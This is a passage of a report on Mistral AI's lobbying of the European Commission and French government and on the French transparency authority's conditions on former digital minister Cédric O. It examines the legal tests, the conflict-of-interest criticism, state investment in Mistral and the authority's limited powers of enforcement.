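Mistral has kept up its contacts with the Commission. Its staff met Werner Stengg, an adviser to Vestager, about the AI Act on 1 March 2024, four days after the Microsoft announcement and less than two weeks before Parliament's final vote. In *Meeting between Werner Stengg and Mistral AI on the AI Act*, the Commission gave Verheecke (2024) the minutes and its "positive reply" to Mistral's meeting request. Mistral later met with commissioners. The 2025 meetings appear in a document request by Clément Pouré. Comte and Crofts (2026) describe the most recent meeting, based on the Commission's official summary.

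| Date | Whom Mistral met | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2024 | Werner Stengg | Adviser to Vestager; the meeting was about the AI Act |
| 21 March 2025 | Stéphane Séjourné | Industrial strategy |
| 10 October 2025 | Michael McGrath | Justice and consumer protection |
| 16 October 2025 | Ekaterina Zaharieva | Research and start-ups |
| 24 February 2026 | Teresa Ribera | Competition |

The meeting with Ribera shows how Mistral's requests have changed. Mensch talked about competing with "hyperscalers", the largest cloud companies, and said that fair competition in AI depended on access to enough electricity and good data. The Commission was then investigating whether to extend the Digital Markets Act, its law on the market power of large platforms, to the cloud businesses of Amazon and Microsoft. Mistral, which had asked the EU not to regulate its own models, was now discussing a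 law that restrains its larger rivals, including Microsoft, one of its investors.

Mistral also wants governments to buy its products. In April 2026 Mensch called for Europe to use public procurement to support its own technology companies and warned that their survival might depend on it (Bertuzzi, 2026, *Public procurement critical for the 'survival' of European tech, Mistral CEO says*). A month later Audrey Herblin-Stoop, Mistral's head of public affairs, told the Assemblée nationale that two EU proposals then under discussion could be used to write a preference for European companies into law and to define a "sovereign" cloud strictly. Mensch estimated that public bodies already accounted for about 20 percent of Mistral's software revenue, half of it from France. The French armed forces ministry is a customer.

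At a conference in California on 17 November 2026, the moderator called Mistral "sort of a personal project of Macron's". Mensch denied it, but said that Macron had been "very helpful" and compared his support to the American president's promotion of American technology. According to eNCA's *Mistral AI not French president's 'personal project'* (2026), Mensch expected European support to continue whoever wins the French presidential election in April 2027, and had already met some of the candidates.

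## The transparency authority's conditions and the conflict-of-interest criticism

Unlike Mensch, O was not free to lobby any official who would see him. For three years after leaving office, a former French minister must ask the transparency authority, the HATVP, before taking paid work in a company. The HATVP can refuse or attach binding conditions, called reservations. It published at least six opinions on O's plans between June 2022 and September 2024. They restricted him less than some critics suggest, and none of them mentions Mistral.

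### Two tests for a former minister

The HATVP first considers the risk of a crime. Under Article 432-13 of the penal code, a former minister may not take part in a private company "by work, advice or capital" if, in the previous three years, he was responsible for supervising it, signing or advising on a contract with it, or proposing or advising on official decisions about its operations. The ban also covers any company that shares at least 30 percent of its capital with such a firm or has an exclusive contract with it. The maximum penalty is three years in prison and a €200,000 fine.

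A prosecutor does not have to show that the minister did the company any favours. Maïa (2026), in *Douze ans au service de l’intégrité publique*, a review of the HATVP's first twelve years by its president, explains that the offence protects the appearance of impartiality as well as the reality. The three years run from the minister's last official act concerning the company, not from the day he left office. The HATVP judges how likely the new job is to expose the former minister to prosecution. It is not a court and does not decide whether anyone has committed the offence.

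The second test is ethical. The HATVP considers whether people could suspect the minister of having favoured a company in the hope of a job there, and whether he could now disrupt the impartial running of the administration, for example by using old contacts or confidential information for his new employer.

The authority can then approve the move, approve it with reservations or declare it incompatible with the person's former duties. Maïa told a parliamentary committee in February 2026 that the HATVP bars fewer than 10 percent of the moves it reviews and allows 75 percent with precautions, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 37* (2026).

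### The opinion of June 2022

O sent the HATVP the first of three requests on 16 May 2022, four days before he left the ministry. He wanted to join the boards of a foundation and an association, and to set up a consulting firm, which became Nopeunteo. The board seats were unpaid, so the HATVP had no power to review them. It approved the consulting firm, with four reservations, in its *Délibération n° 2022-189 du 14 juin 2022* (2022).

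| What O could not do in his private business | Until when |
|---|---|
| Work for, advise or invest in a company he had dealt with in office in the ways Article 432-13 covers, or one closely tied to it | Three years after the official act |
| Provide any service, directly or indirectly, to his former ministries | 6 July 2023 for public accounts; 20 May 2025 for the economy, finance, local government and digital affairs |
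| Approach those ministries, for lobbying or otherwise | The same dates |
| Approach ministers still in office who had served alongside him, or former advisers of his and of related ministers who still held public posts | Three years after he stopped working with each person |

The earlier date for public accounts reflects a change in O's job, since he answered to that minister only until July 2020.

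The consulting firm did not exist yet, so O could not have dealt with it as a minister. The HATVP saw the criminal risk in the clients he might take on and the companies he might invest in, and urged particular care in the digital sector. It suggested that he consult it before taking on a digital client or investing in a digital company within three years of leaving office. It also reminded him that he could never use or reveal confidential information from his time in government, and that he would have to join the public register of lobbyists if his work met the legal definition of interest representation.

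The HATVP's ban on owning shares covered only companies O had dealt with in office and those closely tied to them. For the rest of the digital sector, it only made a non-binding suggestion. Many accounts wrongly describe a ban on all technology shares. Corporate Europe Observatory wrote that the HATVP had forbidden O to "own shares in tech companies", and *French Government Faces Criticism in EU AI Act Negotiations*, an online news summary, makes a similar claim. Yet eight months before the three years were up, the HATVP allowed him to own almost half of a company that would sell educational products and apps.

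### Atos and the later requests

The one request that the HATVP is known to have refused shows how the criminal test works in practice. In October 2022 O asked to join the board of Atos, a large French digital services group. The state had awarded Atos subsidies for quantum computing in January 2021, for 5G and future networks that July, and for cloud computing in November. O's office had made proposals and given advice on this funding. His submission showed that his staff had represented the economy and finance ministry when ministries met to discuss it.

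In its *Délibération n° 2022-407 du 2 novembre 2022* (2022), the HATVP found a "substantial" risk that Cédric O would commit the offence if he joined, so it did not go on to the ethical test.

Mistral was a very different case under this test because its founders created it eleven months after O left office. He therefore could not have supervised it, signed a contract with it or advised on its subsidies while in office. An indirect link through another company is possible in principle, but there is no public evidence of one. On the known facts, the first reservation did not prevent O from owning Mistral shares.

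This is also a weakness of Article 432-13, which deals with past contact between a minister and a particular company. A minister who spent three years shaping policy for an industry can therefore help found a new company in it, but may be barred from joining the board of an established one. In the case of a new company, only the ethical reservations can protect against the use of old contacts.

The HATVP approved O's four later requests, each time with limits on whom he could approach:

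- On 7 November 2023 it allowed him to join the strategic council of La Plateforme_Formation, a private technical college (HATVP's *Délibération n° 2023-243 du 7 novembre 2023* (2023)).
- The same day it approved a seat on the board of Artefact, a data and AI consultancy (HATVP's *Délibération n° 2023-244 du 7 novembre 2023* (2023)).
- On 9 July 2024 it approved a board seat at Solocal, a digital marketing group (HATVP's *Délibération n° 2024-187 du 9 juillet 2024* (2024)).
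- On 27 September 2024 it let him run his new education company and own 49.5 percent of it (HATVP's *Délibération n° 2024-222 du 27 septembre 2024* (2024)). A law passed that July had added a third test, for foreign influence, and the HATVP found no such risk.

For Artefact and Solocal, the HATVP set aside the criminal risk based on O's statement that he had not dealt with either company while in office. The authority relies heavily on what former ministers tell it, though in the Atos case the information O provided counted against him.

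### Whether O consulted the HATVP about Mistral

There is no public record that he did. The HATVP also gives some ethical advice in confidence, so a private consultation remains possible.

It is unclear whether O had to consult the authority about Mistral. The June 2022 opinion covered only the consulting business he had described, and any new professional activity within three years required a new request. If Mistral was simply a client in which his consulting firm, Nopeunteo, also took shares, the opinion arguably covered the work and consulting the authority was only advisable. If co-founding Mistral and running its public affairs was a new activity, he had to submit a request.

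The Assemblée nationale inquiry heard that O held his shares through Nopeunteo, which fits the first interpretation. But co-founding a company goes beyond what most people would call consulting. O submitted separate requests for his board seats, including two in autumn 2023 while he was advising Mistral, so he knew the procedure well. The HATVP has not published a view on which interpretation is right.

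### What O could do in autumn 2023

No published ruling applies the June 2022 reservations to O's work for Mistral. It is therefore a matter of interpretation whether their text would have allowed him, in October 2023, to argue the company's case on foundation models to the people deciding France's position.

O could not contact the economy ministry, including its business directorate, which had worked for him when he was a minister. He also could not contact Bruno Le Maire, the economy minister, who had served alongside him. The ban on contact with the ministry covered the department of Jean-Noël Barrot, the new digital minister, until May 2025, although Barrot had joined the government only after O left. Since July, O had been allowed to contact the public accounts ministry, except for people he had worked with.

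The HATVP's reservations did not name the European Commission, the European Parliament or any other EU institution, so O was free to lobby in Brussels. His job at Mistral was reportedly to handle EU relations, which means the conditions did not cover much of the lobbying that made him controversial.

The HATVP did not name the president either. The president is not a member of the government under the French constitution, so the reservation about fellow ministers did not cover Emmanuel Macron. It would have covered a presidential adviser who had previously worked in O's ministerial office.

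The reservations applied to O, not to Mistral. Mensch was still free to visit Le Maire, and O could perhaps tell him beforehand what to say. The HATVP barred O from providing services to the ministries "directly or indirectly", but left those words out of the ban on approaching them. The text leaves unclear whether a message that O wrote and Mensch delivered would count as an approach by O, though a strict regulator might treat it as one.

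The government's generative AI committee is the hardest case. Élisabeth Borne appointed O to it as prime minister. She had been labour minister while he was in office, so he could not approach her on Mistral's behalf. But she had invited him, and the French word in the reservation, *démarche*, normally means a step that someone takes on their own initiative. The reservations also applied only to his private business, and he could argue that advising the government was a public service.

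However, the committee gave O, a Mistral shareholder, a regular way to advise a former colleague on the industry he had invested in. If he used his seat to argue for the company's interests, that would be hard to distinguish from lobbying. Under the 2013 transparency law, a conflict of interest includes a private interest that only appears to influence how independently someone carries out a function. Even if O was allowed to sit on the committee, his seat is a stronger ground for criticism than his shareholding alone.

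### The Senate, the state bank and the €23 million

Catherine Morin-Desailly attacked O and Mistral over their lobbying during a session of questions to the government in the French Senate. Barrot denied the allegations and pointed to transparency measures, according to *French Government Faces Criticism in EU AI Act Negotiations*. Barrot headed a department that O was not allowed to approach, so he was well placed to know whether O had done so. But he was also defending his own government, and he gave a general denial without listing meetings.

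According to the same summary, critics also complained that France was siding with American technology interests against its own culture and copyright holders, and that O had not disclosed his Mistral shares. Disclosure would have let officials and the public judge his arguments with his interest in mind. However, the HATVP's conditions did not require him to announce his investments publicly, so his failure to do so was not in itself a breach.

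The size of his gain has drawn the most attention. Corporate Europe Observatory, repeating a figure reported elsewhere, wrote in March 2024 that the shares had "reportedly earned him" €23 million. That wording suggests he had received the money, but the figure was more likely an estimate of the shares' value. At Mistral's December 2023 valuation of $2 billion (about €1.85 billion), €23 million would be a stake of around 1.2 percent, which is plausible for an early adviser.

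Mistral was not listed on a stock exchange, and there is no public evidence that O had sold any shares. Even unsold shares give their owner a reason to want the company to do well. By November 2026 Mistral's valuation had risen to $24 billion, according to eNCA. If O kept all his shares, they should now be worth several times the reported figure, even though later funding rounds reduced his percentage stake.

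The state investment bank, Bpifrance, also put public money into both of Mistral's 2023 funding rounds but kept the amounts confidential, the French news site Electron Libre reported in *The BPI's Opaque Dual Investment in Mistral AI*. The site found the secrecy more worrying because a former digital minister had helped finance the company and reportedly owned part of it. Bpifrance invested again in September 2025, in a €1.7 billion round led by the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML, according to Caisse des Dépôts' *Mistral AI raises €1.7B to accelerate technological progress with AI* (2025).

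No public evidence shows that O influenced these decisions. Bpifrance was not among the bodies that the HATVP had told him to avoid. Private funds such as Lightspeed and Andreessen Horowitz also backed Mistral, so the bank had ordinary commercial reasons to invest. But the bank's first investment gave the French state an indirect financial interest in Mistral from June 2023, five months before French negotiators opposed binding rules for the company's models. Outsiders cannot tell how large that interest was without knowing the amounts invested.

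### The HATVP's file and O's answers

Electron Libre's *The HATVP is investigating a case against Cédric O* reports that the HATVP has confirmed opening a file on O. The headline goes further than the confirmation, because the HATVP had said in 2022 that it would regularly monitor his compliance with the reservations, so it could have opened a file without suspecting a breach. Electron Libre linked the file to months of questions about his career since leaving the government.

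No outcome is public. If the HATVP learns of facts that could amount to a breach, it must ask the former minister to explain them, publish a special report in the *Journal officiel* (the official gazette), and send the case to the public prosecutor. It did this in 2018 with Fleur Pellerin, another former digital minister. No such report on O is known. The approvals of July and September 2024 dealt with other companies, so they do not clear him on Mistral.

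At the start of the May 2026 hearing at the Assemblée nationale, where O testified under oath, the inquiry's chairman, Philippe Latombe, asked him to declare any public or private interest that might influence his testimony. O mentioned his new company and that he had co-founded Mistral, but did not say whether he still owned Mistral shares, or how many.

The hearing came closest to the conflict-of-interest charge when Chatelain, the rapporteur, observed that people speak differently when they represent the state and when they represent a company. O replied that his views had never changed. That answers the accusation that Mistral bought his opinions, but not the concern behind the HATVP's reservations that a former minister can use his contacts to help a company even when he sincerely believes its arguments.

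Nobody at the hearing asked him about those reservations. This is surprising, because Latombe had raised the case himself three months earlier.

### The HATVP's power to check

In February 2026, Latombe questioned Maïa before parliament voted on whether to give Maïa a new term as the HATVP's president. Without naming O, Latombe described a former digital minister who had become a shareholder and adviser at a well-known French AI company and lobbied the European institutions for it. He said some of the authority's decisions could seem too permissive, and worried that former ministers in such a field might reuse privileged information.

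According to the Assemblée nationale transcript, Maïa replied that the case raised the question of whether the HATVP could enforce its reservations. He would not say whether the law was too permissive, since that was for parliament to decide. In his written answers for the same hearing, *Réponse de M. Jean Maïa au questionnaire*, he said that the authority had set up a unit to search publicly available information, partly to help it follow up reservations, and had adopted a new plan for its checks.

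Maïa was blunter in his May 2026 review, calling the authority's legal tools for monitoring compliance with its opinions insufficient. The HATVP can ask a former minister for explanations and documents, and withholding them is an offence punishable by up to a year in prison and a €15,000 fine. But it has no legal right to demand information from the administration or the company concerned, and it cannot impose financial penalties itself. The review cites a 2025 report by France's national audit court, which also found that weak monitoring damaged the system's credibility.

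The HATVP could therefore have asked O whether he had contacted the economy ministry on Mistral's behalf in autumn 2023, but it could not have required the ministry or Mistral to hand over their correspondence with him. A truthful answer might have been enough, but the authority would have had little means of checking it. The lack of a published finding against O is therefore only weak evidence that he complied with the conditions, though the existence of a file is no evidence that he broke them.

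Maïa proposed giving the HATVP a right to obtain information from public bodies and private companies so that it could follow up its opinions. La Lettre's *HATVP : Jean Maïa cuisiné en tout petit comité au Sénat* (2026) reported on 7 December that a government bill on public integrity had since reached the Senate, but had lost several provisions he wanted. He discussed financial penalties and the "initiative criterion" in particular with Catherine Di Folco, the senator in charge of the bill. Under that criterion, French lobbying rules count only contacts that the lobbyist starts, not those that an official starts.
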